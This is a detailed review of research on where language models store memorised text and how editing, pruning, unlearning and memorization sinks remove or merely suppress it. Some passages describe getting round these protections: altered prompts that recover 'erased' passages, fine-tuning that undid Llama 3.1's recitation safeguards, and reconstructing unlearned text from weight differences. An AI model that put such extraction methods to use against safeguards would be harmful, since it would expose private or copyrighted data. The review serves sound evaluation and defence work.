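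Accuracy fell most on rarer facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed. This fits the averaging argument, because few texts use the weights that encode a rare fact.

Arithmetic is harder to explain. In one problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few texts require, but their ranking does not show which explanation is right.

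Balanced Subnet kept more of the facts and arithmetic, but it often replaced a memorised passage with "measure measure measure". After the curvature edit, the model usually still produced readable text.

### Heads that a benchmark does not need

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed attention heads instead of pieces of MLP matrices. They gave every head a switch, froze the model's weights and trained the switches to minimise

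max(0, E_pruned − E_original) + λ × (soft count of heads left on)

where E is the prediction error on a benchmark and λ sets the reward for switching heads off. The first term is zero as long as the pruned model predicts the benchmark at least as well as the original. Memorised text plays no part in the choice.

They tested each pruned model on sequences it could recite before pruning. The table shows results from the 32-token test, with heads chosen on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each random row is an average over five random selections of the same number of heads.

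| Model and heads removed | Heads left | WikiText perplexity | Sequences recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, none | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| GPT-2 XL, 729 chosen | 471 | 9.16 | 473 |
| GPT-2 XL, 729 random | 471 | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia 2.8B, none | 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Pythia 2.8B, 396 chosen | 628 | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Pythia 2.8B, 396 random | 628 | 18.30 | 4,326 |

Removing random heads from GPT-2 XL stopped slightly more recitation than removing the chosen ones, but only because it badly damaged the model. The Pythia result is more informative, because removing the chosen heads stopped more recitation than removing random ones and also improved perplexity. That advantage disappeared in the 50-token test, where 4,770 and 4,661 sequences were still recited.

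The improvement in perplexity is weak evidence about the model's general usefulness. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the switches on one part of WikiText and measured perplexity on another, so the pruned model may have become specialised for encyclopaedia articles. They report each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark used to choose its heads. They did not test recall of facts, one of the abilities the curvature edit damaged.

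They also chose heads using a second benchmark, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. After they removed the 558 heads chosen this way from GPT-2 XL, the model still recited 1,133 sequences, and its accuracy on LAMBADA was almost unchanged. Since removing different sets of heads reduced recitation, they conclude that memorisation is distributed across the attention mechanism.

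The two sets can't be entirely different, however. Together they contain 1,287 heads, and the model has 1,200, so at least 87 heads belong to both. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro do not report the overlap, and the shared heads could be responsible for much of the effect. In the Pythia models the sets are small enough to be separate, so a test of the heads unique to each set would be easy to run. (The random comparison for LAMBADA is also doubtful in GPT-2 XL. Its three recitation counts are identical to those for WikiText, although it removed 171 fewer heads.)

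They propose that many heads together make the model unusually confident when it recites memorised text. On such text, heads more often put over 95% of their attention on a single position, and those heads more often focused on the same one. In GPT-2 XL, the average gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens was 7.68 on memorised sequences and 2.02 on others. A gap of 7.68 makes the top token about 2,200 times as probable as the runner-up. Pruning reduced the gap on memorised sequences to 3.86, which makes the top token about 47 times as probable, and barely changed the gap on other text.

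Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call this evidence correlational. The direction of causation is also unclear, because they averaged the gap over the tokens the model generated. Once a pruned model departs from the memorised text, it generates ordinary text, for which the gap is small anyway. The failed recitation may therefore partly cause the lower average.

### Bypassing attention in the later layers

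Menta and colleagues bypassed attention by making each position attend only to itself, rather than by setting a layer's attention output to zero, which tends to make a model produce gibberish. Bypassing a single late layer had less effect in larger models, but bypassing any quarter of the layers at once brought exact recitation close to zero in all six models. Bypassing the last quarter lowered benchmark scores the least. If only the later layers held the text, bypassing an earlier quarter must have stopped recitation in some other way, such as by cutting off information that the later layers need. The same reasoning applies to bypassing the last quarter if only the earlier layers held the text.

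They also argue mathematically that depth matters. A change in an early layer passes through more layers before it reaches the output, so the upper limit on its effect is larger. This makes it plausible that changes in late layers have smaller effects. But the argument compares upper limits, not actual effects, and it applies to any text, so it is not evidence that late attention stores memorised passages.

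*Pruning as a Defense* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a different kind of pruning. Pruning only the attention layers reduced memorisation most but noticeably raised perplexity, while pruning the deeper layers reduced it with less harm.

### Text that a model guesses and text that it recalls

Stoehr and colleagues linked memorisation to a head in an early layer, whereas Menta and colleagues pointed to late layers. *Guess or Recall?* suggests that the two groups were largely studying different kinds of text. In Pythia 12B, attention in the lower layers marked guessed text most clearly, with a peak at layer 6. There, tokens in the continuation attended to matching places in the prompt, as expected when a model copies a repeating pattern. Recalled text stood out in the last layers, and non-memorised text in the middle layers.

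According to *Guess or Recall?*, 54% of the samples used by Stoehr and colleagues were code, whose regular syntax makes much of a continuation predictable from the prompt. This predictability would explain the early head. If ordinary prediction relies more on the middle layers, it would also explain why Menta and colleagues could bypass late attention with little loss of performance.

The explanation is based on the attention that a classifier used to tell the groups apart, and the model may not need that same attention to produce the text. *Guess or Recall?* recommends testing this directly by bypassing attention separately for each kind of text. If the explanation is right, bypassing attention in the late layers should stop recalled passages much more often than guessed ones.

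### How training strengthens and erases a passage

Eichin and colleagues approached bulk removal through the history of the weights. In their decomposition, the contribution of training example z to the change in prediction error on a passage x is

−(sensitivity of x) × (size of the update from z) × (alignment)

Sensitivity measures how strongly the error on x responds to changes in the weights. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the update from z points in a direction that helps x. If the sensitivity is 2, the update size 0.01 and the alignment 0.3, training on z lowers the error on x by 0.006. If the alignment is negative, training on z raises the error on x, so the model partly forgets x.

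In Pythia 1B, memorised passages with more than five copies in the training data had an alignment of about 0.3 to 0.4 with the update from their own text. The alignment was about 0.25 for memorised passages with fewer copies and 0.18 for passages the model did not memorise. The frequently copied passages aligned negatively with the rest of the training data, which kept pushing the model away from them. Eichin and colleagues conclude that these passages need repetition to stay memorised. The rarely copied ones had close to zero alignment with other data, so they could stay memorised without repetition.

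Those rarely copied passages look like the ones in the averaging argument, each with a direction that the model doesn't use for other texts. If so, the curvature edit should remove them more cleanly than text with many copies. Comparing the edit's effect on passages with different numbers of copies would test this.

The difference between the two groups seems to conflict with *Guess or Recall?*, which found no separate attention pattern for rarely copied text. Both results can be right, because *Guess or Recall?* describes attention in the finished model, while the other result describes how training changed all the weights. Eichin and colleagues had also filtered out most code and repeating patterns, which were a major source of error for the classifiers.

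Ranking weights by these contributions made it possible to stop nearly all recitation of 64 sequences by zeroing fewer than 20,000 weights, about 0.002% of those outside the embeddings. When the ranking used contributions from only the first 2,000 training steps, about 0.02% had to be zeroed. In the smaller interventions, the loss on other text rose by less than 0.1, which raises perplexity by less than 11%.

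They chose the weights and tested the result on the same 64 sequences, so it is unknown whether the edit would also stop the model from reciting other sequences. They also tried including the input embeddings, which had received some of the highest scores, but zeroing those weights damaged ordinary prediction as fast as it reduced recitation. A weight may therefore contribute a lot to learning a passage without being a good place to remove it.

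### One wrong token is enough

All these methods score highly on a test that is easy to pass, because even a small chance of error at each token compounds over a long recitation. A 6.8% chance of error per token would be enough to reduce 48-token recitation to 3.4%, as the curvature edit did, since 0.932⁴⁸ is about 0.034. A model with that error rate would still predict 93% of the passage's tokens correctly when given the preceding text.

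With the same figures, a recovery test would appear to fail. Suppose moving a component into a model that had never trained on the passage gave that model a 93.2% success rate on each token. The model would still recite all 48 tokens only 3.4% of the time.

The curvature edit did more than this minimum. Exact matches averaged 6.6 tokens after the edit, whereas a steady 6.8% error rate would give about 13. Merullo and colleagues also counted near-copies, in which up to a quarter of the tokens needed correction. Only 8.8% of passages met this looser standard, so most outputs differed substantially from the original.

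Some passages had not been fully removed. Given "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four,", the edited model continued with "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they", which matches the novel except for the added word "London". An exact-match test counts this as a successful removal. The same model still continued the opening of the United States Constitution correctly.

Head pruning also suggests that much of the memorised text remains in the model. In GPT-2 XL, 8.5% of sequences survived pruning in the 32-token test and 23% in the 50-token test, even though errors have more chances to accumulate in a longer recitation. The two tests use different sets of sequences, and the longer test also uses a longer prompt, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the extra context probably helped the pruned model recite the passage, which it could do only if the remaining weights still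 held much of the necessary information.

All four groups relied on greedy decoding. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* found that, under greedy decoding, Llama 1 13B produced a slightly different version of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, but sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step had a 14% chance of producing the exact passage. A passage that greedy decoding no longer reproduces after bulk removal may therefore still appear in ordinary use, and altered prompts may also bring it out.

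### A general reduction does not locate a passage

Bernstein and colleagues distinguish this kind of removal from unlearning, because it cannot make a network forget one chosen example and keep the others. The curvature method depends on averaging, which discards the information needed to pick one out. In the example with 1,000 passages, every private direction has an average curvature of 0.5. An editor can delete them all but cannot tell from the ranking which direction belongs to which passage.

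The fall in recitation does not show how widely each passage is stored either. If each passage depended on three pieces of a matrix that no other passage used, deleting all the low-curvature pieces would stop every recitation. The same would happen if each passage depended slightly on thousands of shared pieces. Storage would be highly local in the first case and distributed in the second, but recitation would fall by the same amount.

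An experimenter could distinguish these cases by restoring small groups of the deleted pieces to the edited model and recording which passages return. If each passage returned with its own small group, and random groups of the same size had no such effect, bulk removal would provide a way to locate individual passages. If nearly all the pieces had to be restored before any passage returned in full, each passage would depend on a large share of what the edit removed. The experimenter should score single tokens as well as whole recitations, since restoring a group could bring back most of a passage without producing an exact match.

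## Whether erased passages return under other prompts

An edited model may stop reciting a passage from one prompt and still recite it from another. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish two aims that researchers often conflate. Removal takes the effect of chosen training data out of the model's weights, and is usually judged against a model retrained from scratch without that data. Suppression keeps chosen content out of the model's outputs. An edit that stops the recitation from only one prompt achieves a little suppression and perhaps no removal.

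Huang and colleagues tested three unlearning methods for this weakness on GPT-Neo 125M. The first, gradient ascent, is ordinary training in reverse. It changes the weights θ to raise the prediction error E on the passage to be forgotten:

θ ← θ + η ∇E(passage; θ)

Here η is the step size. E has no upper limit, so too many steps ruin the model, and Huang and colleagues took only 10. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, treats gradient ascent as the typical method for removal, but the rule can raise the total error without erasing the whole passage. Cutting the probability of one token from 0.99 to one in a million raises the total error about as much as cutting the probability of each of the 50 tokens from 0.99 to 0.75.

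The other two methods were sparse fine-tuning, which changes only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, and neuron pruning, which switches off the 0.1% of neurons that a trained mask selects.

### Shifted and reworded prompts

The test used 90 passages, each with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation that the model had memorised. Huang and colleagues altered the prompts in two ways:

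- A shifted prompt covers a different stretch of the same passage. It either adds up to 20 tokens of the continuation or drops up to 29 tokens from the start.
- A reworded prompt replaces one word, or one run of digits or letters, with a similar one. ChatGPT suggested about ten substitutes for each word.

This gave about 1,000 altered prompts per passage. For each kind of prompt, the score is the longest match with the memorised continuation that any prompt of that kind produced. The table gives the average scores, in tokens.

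| Method | Original prompt | Best shifted prompt | Best reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the first two methods, the share of passages the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% to 56%. Neuron pruning was more resistant to this, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text when given an altered prompt.

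Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with Shakespeare's first sonnet and a model that had undergone neuron pruning. Given the first three lines, the pruned model invented a line of verse and then repeated a saying about books and travel. When a shifted prompt added two more lines and the start of a third, up to "Feed'st thy light's", the model completed the rest of the memorised text correctly. When a reworded prompt changed "thereby" to "thereThrough", the model recited the next line and the word "But", then made up its own verse.

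Huang and colleagues conclude that these methods do not completely remove the memorised information. They designed the reworded prompts to test their view that abstract states trigger recitation, but one of the substitutions, "thereThrough", is not really a synonym. In another example, replacing "NOT TO BE" with "stay" at the start of a legal notice brought back the whole continuation. Testing random substitutions would show whether similarity of meaning matters or whether almost any small change can get around the edit.

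### How much of the rise comes from the test

Taking the best of many attempts is enough to raise the score. If each of 1,000 prompts had an independent 0.1% chance of producing a full passage, at least one would succeed for 63% of passages. Huang and colleagues also include the original prompt in the set of shifted prompts, so the set's best score cannot be lower than the original's.

Some shifted prompts supply words from the passage itself. In the sonnet example these come to at least 22 tokens, slightly over the stated limit of 20. The score evidently excludes them, because otherwise every passage would score at least 20 on the longest prompt, and the average for neuron pruning is 14. But the supplied words can still help the model continue past a blocked token. If an edit blocks only the tenth token, the same model scores 9 on the original prompt but can score 40 on a prompt that includes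 the first ten tokens. The higher score correctly shows that the later part of the passage is still there.

Neuron pruning lowered the model's accuracy on the target passages by only about 25 percentage points on Chang and colleagues' measure, which always gives the model the correct preceding text. The model therefore still predicted roughly three-quarters of the tokens. A model that got each token right 75% of the time, independently, would average 3 correct tokens before its first mistake, close to the 4 that Huang and colleagues measured. Adding 0 to 20 tokens provides 21 starting points, and the model would average about 8 correct tokens from the best of them. More than a third of the rise from 4 to 14 could therefore come from trying more starting points. Neuron pruning looks like the most thorough of the three methods partly because the exact-match score counts only the tokens before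 the first mistake.

The rise in full recitation is harder to explain away. If the model generated all 50 matching tokens, the prompt supplied none of them, so it must have been a shortened or reworded prompt.

GPT-Neo had memorised a 64-digit hexadecimal code from a data file. After gradient ascent, it got the code wrong when given the original prompt, which includes the first eight digits. When the prompt began a few characters later, the edited model produced the other 56 digits correctly. This example alone shows that the code was still in the weights, because the chance of guessing those digits is about one in 10^67, too small for a thousand attempts or skill at predicting text to explain the result.

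### Controls that would settle the matter

The tests on ordinary prose lack a comparison with a model that never trained on the passages. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show why a search over prompts needs this comparison in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They used an automated search to find a prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same search also found a prompt that produced a remark a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

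A model can sometimes predict the next few tokens of a passage it has never seen, so short matches are weaker evidence of memorisation. On Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of passages written later. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length could therefore be ordinary prediction. At 50 tokens, the rate for later passages was close to zero, which makes full matches at that length much safer evidence. The increase of 7 to 10 tokens after neuron pruning is short enough that it needs to be compared with results on text the model wasn't trained on.

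Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. Score the candidate passage s and N comparable passages W that the model never saw, using exactly the same procedure, and compute

p = (1 + number of W with score(W) ≥ score(s)) / (N + 1)

For the stress tests, the score would be the longest match over all 1,000 altered prompts. If an edited model scored 31 tokens on an erased passage and at most 9 on each of 99 unseen passages, p would be 0.01. Factors that inflate scores generally, such as repeated attempts or helpful prompts, also raise the scores of the unseen passages.

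*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) sampled up to 128 answers per question from models that had supposedly unlearned the facts. The chance of at least one revealing answer rose sharply with the number of samples. Three unlearned models gave a new bus route number, 669, within 64 samples, but so did the model retrained without the text. Without this comparison, the test can indicate a leak where none exists. Short answers like this one are much easier to produce by luck than a paragraph.

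The Hubble models of Wei and colleagues would suit a proper version of the stress test, because they come with comparable passages that never entered the training data. An experimenter should also run the altered prompts on the model before the edit. If 400 of 1,000 prompts produced the passage before the edit and only 20 of those still do afterwards, the edit has blocked 95% of the prompts known to work. A maximum score would not show that reduction.

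### Two later methods under the same test

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 ways to reduce memorisation. The best method, Balanced Subnet, trains a mask that switches off individual weights. The training raises the error on memorised passages, with a penalty for switching off weights that are needed for other text. On Pythia 6.9B, a version without the penalty reduced recitation from 89.3% to 3.2% but raised perplexity from 19.5 to 29.4. Balanced Subnet reduced recitation to 6.5%, raised perplexity to 22.7, and took about four minutes.

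Sakarvadia and colleagues write that such methods remove memorised information "rapidly and precisely". They show that the model no longer recites the passages from the usual prompts, which is evidence that the passages are suppressed. Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* reports that Balanced Subnet also corrupts some sequences it was not meant to change.

Merullo and colleagues later ran the shifted prompts, but not the reworded ones, on Balanced Subnet and on their own edits, which delete the parts of MLP weights that matter least for text in general. Average match lengths, in tokens, were:

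| Method, on OLMo-2 | Original prompt | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced Subnet | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Curvature edit | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| Singular-value edit | 6.3 | 12.8 |

Merullo and colleagues describe these methods as more robust than the earlier ones because match lengths rose by 5 to 7 tokens instead of 13 to 16. But the match lengths still doubled, a larger proportional rise than with gradient ascent. The comparison also omits neuron pruning, for which the match length reached 14 tokens in the earlier test, about the same as for the curvature edit here. The two tests used different models and passages, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed any memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

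### Recovering text by retraining or from inside the model

Further training has brought back text that chatbots had been trained to withhold. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, undid Llama 3.1's safeguards against recitation by fine-tuning a tiny fraction of its weights, mostly in the lower layers. A change that small is unlikely to have taught the model whole books, so the text must still have been in the model.

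*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. In one experiment, its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on Haruki Murakami's novels, then gave it plot summaries of books by other authors. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the 85–90% figure is invalid. It counts any match of five or more words, pooled over 100 outputs per excerpt, and the prompts are detailed summaries that can leak the wording. The study also has no control with unseen books. The stress tests have the same weaknesses, but less severely, since Huang and colleagues at least measured long matches. Cooper accepts that the longest spans, which run to hundreds of words, are real recitation. Fine-tuning can therefore restore recitation that had been blocked, but the 85–90% figure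 does not measure how much memorised text it can recover.

Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, look beyond a model's outputs. They reactivate internal features that belong to a supposedly forgotten class and check whether the old behaviour returns. They report that information often treated as deleted is still present inside the network. This test would need strict controls if applied to long passages, because an optimised vector can make even a small model produce text it has never seen.

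*TRACE* (2026) reconstructs unlearned text by comparing a model's weights before and after unlearning, without prior knowledge of the text. This shows that an edit can reveal the text it was meant to remove. It doesn't prove that the edited model retains the text, because the attacker also has the original model, which still contains it. Developers often keep earlier versions of a model for audits, and would have to guard them.

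Recovery tests can also change which method looks best. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from its survey that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal.

### What suppression and removal are worth

A single successful extraction may be enough to violate someone's privacy. Someone looking for a phone number can try a thousand prompts, so their best result is the right measure of that risk, though it is a poor measure of how much an edit removed. Suppression is more useful when the developer runs the model and can limit queries or filter outputs than when the weights are public and anyone can fine-tune them.

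European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers often take this right to cover trained models, though Bogen and colleagues note that this is still debated. If it does, blocking the output would not satisfy an erasure request. Retraining without the data would, but the model could still produce something similar from what it learned elsewhere.

In copyright law, whether suppression helps depends on what counts as the copy. If the weights themselves contain one, as the German court held for song lyrics, blocking a prompt does not remove it. If only outputs matter, making recitation impractical may be enough. Cooper and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that only 12.3% would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts at a given prompt. A user sending a thousand queries a second would need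 almost seven times the age of the universe to extract the least likely text that passes their strictest threshold. An edit that made a whole book that hard to extract would have removed little from the weights, but no reader could use the model in place of the book.

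## Training a model so that memorised text can be removed

Edits to a finished model often leave a memorised passage recoverable, partly because nobody knows which weights hold it. A developer training a new model can try to decide in advance where the model will store repeated text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) reserved some neurons for repeated text and switched them off after training.

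### Why repeated stories are hard to cut out

Ghosal and colleagues first tested how well removal works after ordinary training. They trained a model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 simple children's stories that each appeared once and 100 that each appeared 128 times. In a second version, they attached random tokens to the 100 repeated stories. They used Hard Concrete and integrated gradients, two of the methods that Chang and colleagues had compared, to look for the neurons responsible for memorising the repeated stories, and switched those neurons off.

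Removing ordinary repeated stories worsened the model's predictions on new stories more than removing repeated stories with random tokens did. Integrated gradients worked very well on the random tokens but poorly on the ordinary stories.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a model's memory of natural text becomes entangled with its general language ability, and they give a mathematical reason. Suppose that memorising a token requires raising its score by 1. A feature of size 1 that the model uses for no other text could do this with a weight of 1. If four features of size 1 that the model already uses for other text raise the score together, each needs a weight change of only 0.25, and the sum of the squared changes is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 instead of 1. In simple two-layer linear networks, training ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, so it favours the shared features.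 The proof assumes that the shared features alone can fit all the training data, which may not hold in a real language model.

The experiment scored removal by the rise in prediction error, which was bound to make random tokens look easier to remove than stories. A model that has never seen a story can still predict much of it, so removing the memory should raise the error only to the level for a new story. The error on random tokens can rise much further. The scoring method doesn't explain the greater damage to new stories, which is better evidence of entanglement.

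### Giving each text its own neurons

As a remedy, Ghosal and colleagues let repeated stories change only the reserved neurons and all other stories change only the rest. The model became worse at predicting new stories, apparently because most of its neurons could no longer learn from the repeated ones. Switching off the reserved neurons made it worse still, because they had been active for every story and the rest of the network had come to depend on their output.

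Memorization Sinks avoids both problems by letting some neurons learn from everything:

1. In each MLP layer, 70% of the neurons are shared and active for all text. The other 30% form a pool of sinks.
2. Each text has an identity number, which determines a random 30% of the pool. Only those sinks are active for that text, and the same ones are active every time it appears.
3. All active neurons learn from the text in the usual way.
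4. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

Each layer of the 344-million-parameter model has 4,096 MLP neurons, so about 1,230 are sinks, and about 370 of those are active for any one story. Two unrelated stories share about 110 active sinks.

Repeated text collects in the sinks because other texts activate those neurons less often and so erase less from them. Suppose each appearance of a passage adds 1 unit of memory to every active neuron, and every other text removes 0.004 units from each neuron it activates. After 100 appearances among 20,000 other texts, a shared neuron retains 100 − 80, or 20 units. A sink is active for only 30% of the other texts, so it retains 100 − 24, or 76 units. General rules of language survive in the shared neurons because many texts reinforce them. Once the sinks predict the passage well, little error remains for the shared neurons to learn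 from.

Eichin and colleagues found that other training data pushed Pythia models away from passages with many copies, but hardly away from passages with few, which fits this account. Passages with few copies should therefore fade less in the shared neurons, so sinks may capture them less well. The small experiment could not show this, because each repeated story had 128 copies.

### What remains with the sinks off

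In the small model, switching off the sinks raised the error on repeated stories from almost zero to about 66% of the error of a model that had not memorised them. The model predicted new stories about as well as one trained in the ordinary way.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. Most of the data came from SlimPajama, a general training collection, and the rest from 5,000 repeated children's stories. After ordinary training, the error was about 200 times lower on repeated stories than on new ones. Removing the sinks closed at least half of this gap, and predictions on new stories were again no worse than after ordinary training.

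These results measure prediction error rather than recitation, and closing half the gap between memorised and new stories could greatly reduce exact matches. Suppose the error on new stories is 1.5 per token, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the token's probability. An error 200 times lower on memorised text gives a 69% chance of sampling 50 memorised tokens exactly. Closing half the gap reduces that chance to less than one in a quadrillion, even though the shared neurons still provide half of the advantage gained from memorisation. The model could also still recite a few stories even if the average error is high.

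Removing the sinks erased more of the memorised stories than cutting out neurons after ordinary training did, for the same damage to new stories. Ghosal and colleagues tuned Hard Concrete for the lowest error on new stories, which may have limited how much it removed. Removing the sinks did more damage in smaller models, but still less than the two other methods.

A model with sinks could also help to interpret the patching experiment by Huang and colleagues. Turning its sinks on and off gives two versions that differ only in known neurons. An experimenter could patch the prompt's internal states from the version with sinks on into the version with sinks off. If this recovered one or two tokens but not four, the same result in Pythia would not be evidence that Pythia's memorised passages are spread through the network.

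### Removing one source and keeping the rest

Switching off the whole pool removes all the text stored there. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) made removal selective by giving each source its own sinks. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Its MLP layers had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, with 100 of the sinks active for each article.

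To unlearn an article, they ran the model with that article's sinks replaced by those of the most similar other article. The model lost most facts that appeared only in the removed article and kept those that other articles also contained, much like a model retrained without the article. The model averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

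Another experiment treated the seven *Harry Potter* books as one source, alongside 5,000 clusters of web pages. With the books' sinks turned off, the model's error on their text matched that of a model never trained on them. Optimised prompts did not extract more of the text, and further training on part of the books did not bring back the rest any faster. In an ordinary model, 10 training steps were enough to undo a conventional unlearning method.

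This removal was thorough, but the printed example doesn't show the removal of a passage the model could recite. Given most of the first sentence, the model continued with a jumble about Hogwarts and Dudley instead of Rowling's words, even with the books' sinks on.

The sinks also stayed in the weights throughout these tests, so anyone with the weights and the books' identity number could switch them back on. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can permanently delete a source by zeroing its sinks, but they did not test this. Deleting one article would remove about 1.25% of every other article's sinks, and deleting 100 would remove about 72% of the pool. Collateral damage would therefore grow as more articles were deleted, unless the pool were much larger.

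### Reserving weights for a topic

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced an earlier and more general method, gradient routing, in *Gradient Routing*. The developer chooses which weights each piece of training data should change, and blocks or reduces its effect on the other weights. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues directed what was learned from 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

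Deleting these neurons raised the error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it initially did more damage to general performance than to virology, the intended target. Brief training on web text repaired most of this damage. After the model also trained on two virology documents, its error was still 0.18 above the original level on virology text, but only 0.03 above on web text.

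In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced the dependence on the reserved weights by switching them off whenever the model trained on text labelled as unrelated. In one test, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish, reserved some weights for Spanish, and left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. With 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the rest of the network learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was higher in smaller models.

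Unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights, which had already specialised in Spanish. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

In a larger model trained on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues reserved weights for biology and then deleted them. The model needed 350 steps of further training to regain its knowledge of biology, the same number as a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects. A model treated with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which disrupts a finished model's internal states on chosen topics, needed only 50 steps. Reserving the weights made training about 5–6% less efficient.

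The most recent version for pretraining is GRAM, which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. It adds a separate module for each restricted topic, and they tested it on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In one test, they labelled only half of the training data. With the relevant modules deleted, GRAM predicted the restricted topics as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Models trained without the labelled documents on those topics did as well as an ordinary model after 85% of its training, because they had still learned from the unlabelled ones. In a blog post, Roland and colleagues say that Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models, and that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed topics in absolute terms.

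These experiments removed languages and subjects, not particular passages. Leakage that hardly matters for a language could matter for a passage with many copies. If 0.7% of the learning from 10,000 unrecognised copies leaked, the rest of the network would learn about as much as it would from 70 copies, which might be enough to memorise the passage.

### Recognising the copies

Memorization Sinks depends on copies of a text receiving the same identity. It tolerated up to 10% wrong identities but isolated memorised text much less well at 50%. In the larger experiments, the identity was a hash, a number computed from all the tokens in a document, so changing one comma would assign the document an unrelated set of sinks. A famous paragraph quoted on thousands of different web pages would likewise get different sinks on each page. Only the shared neurons would be active for every copy, so they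 would probably memorise it.

Near-copies matter because models can learn from them together. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model research, describes evidence that a model can assemble a memorised text from partly overlapping versions.

A developer who can recognise copies can also delete them before training. Gan and colleagues describe this as standard practice, and it reduces memorisation. Sinks instead let the model learn general lessons from the repeated text. A 360-million-parameter model with sinks predicted new children's stories better than one trained on a single copy of each story. But such stories were rare in the training data, which made extra copies unusually useful.

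Another option is to remove the texts that a model is most likely to memorise before training. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) used a classifier to find the riskiest 10% of sequences in a collection of computer code. Leaving them out reduced memorisation from 3.71% to 1.86%, while leaving out a random 10% reduced it only to 3.65%. A developer can also change the training loss so that the model never learns to predict certain tokens in a text. The loss must exclude the same tokens in every copy of the text, so this method also depends on recognising repeats. These methods are simpler than isolating memorised text, but they do not help a developer remove a source after training.

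### Models that are already trained

Sinks can't remove text that a finished model has already memorised in its ordinary weights. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* reports experiments from 2026 on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but those experiments isolate only what a model learns during later training.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move existing knowledge into new weights. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. They added eight experts to every layer and continued training, so that hazardous text changed only the new experts and general text changed only the old ones. They then deleted the new experts and applied RMU, an unlearning method, to the hazardous knowledge that remained.

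Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 83.2% to 32.4% (guessing would give 25%). Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy on the hazardous biology questions rose to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model that had undergone only RMU.

In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the clean-up then reduced it to 29.6%, so much of the knowledge had remained in the original weights. Jin and colleagues did not test recitation, and a model could fail questions about a subject but still reproduce a memorised passage on it.
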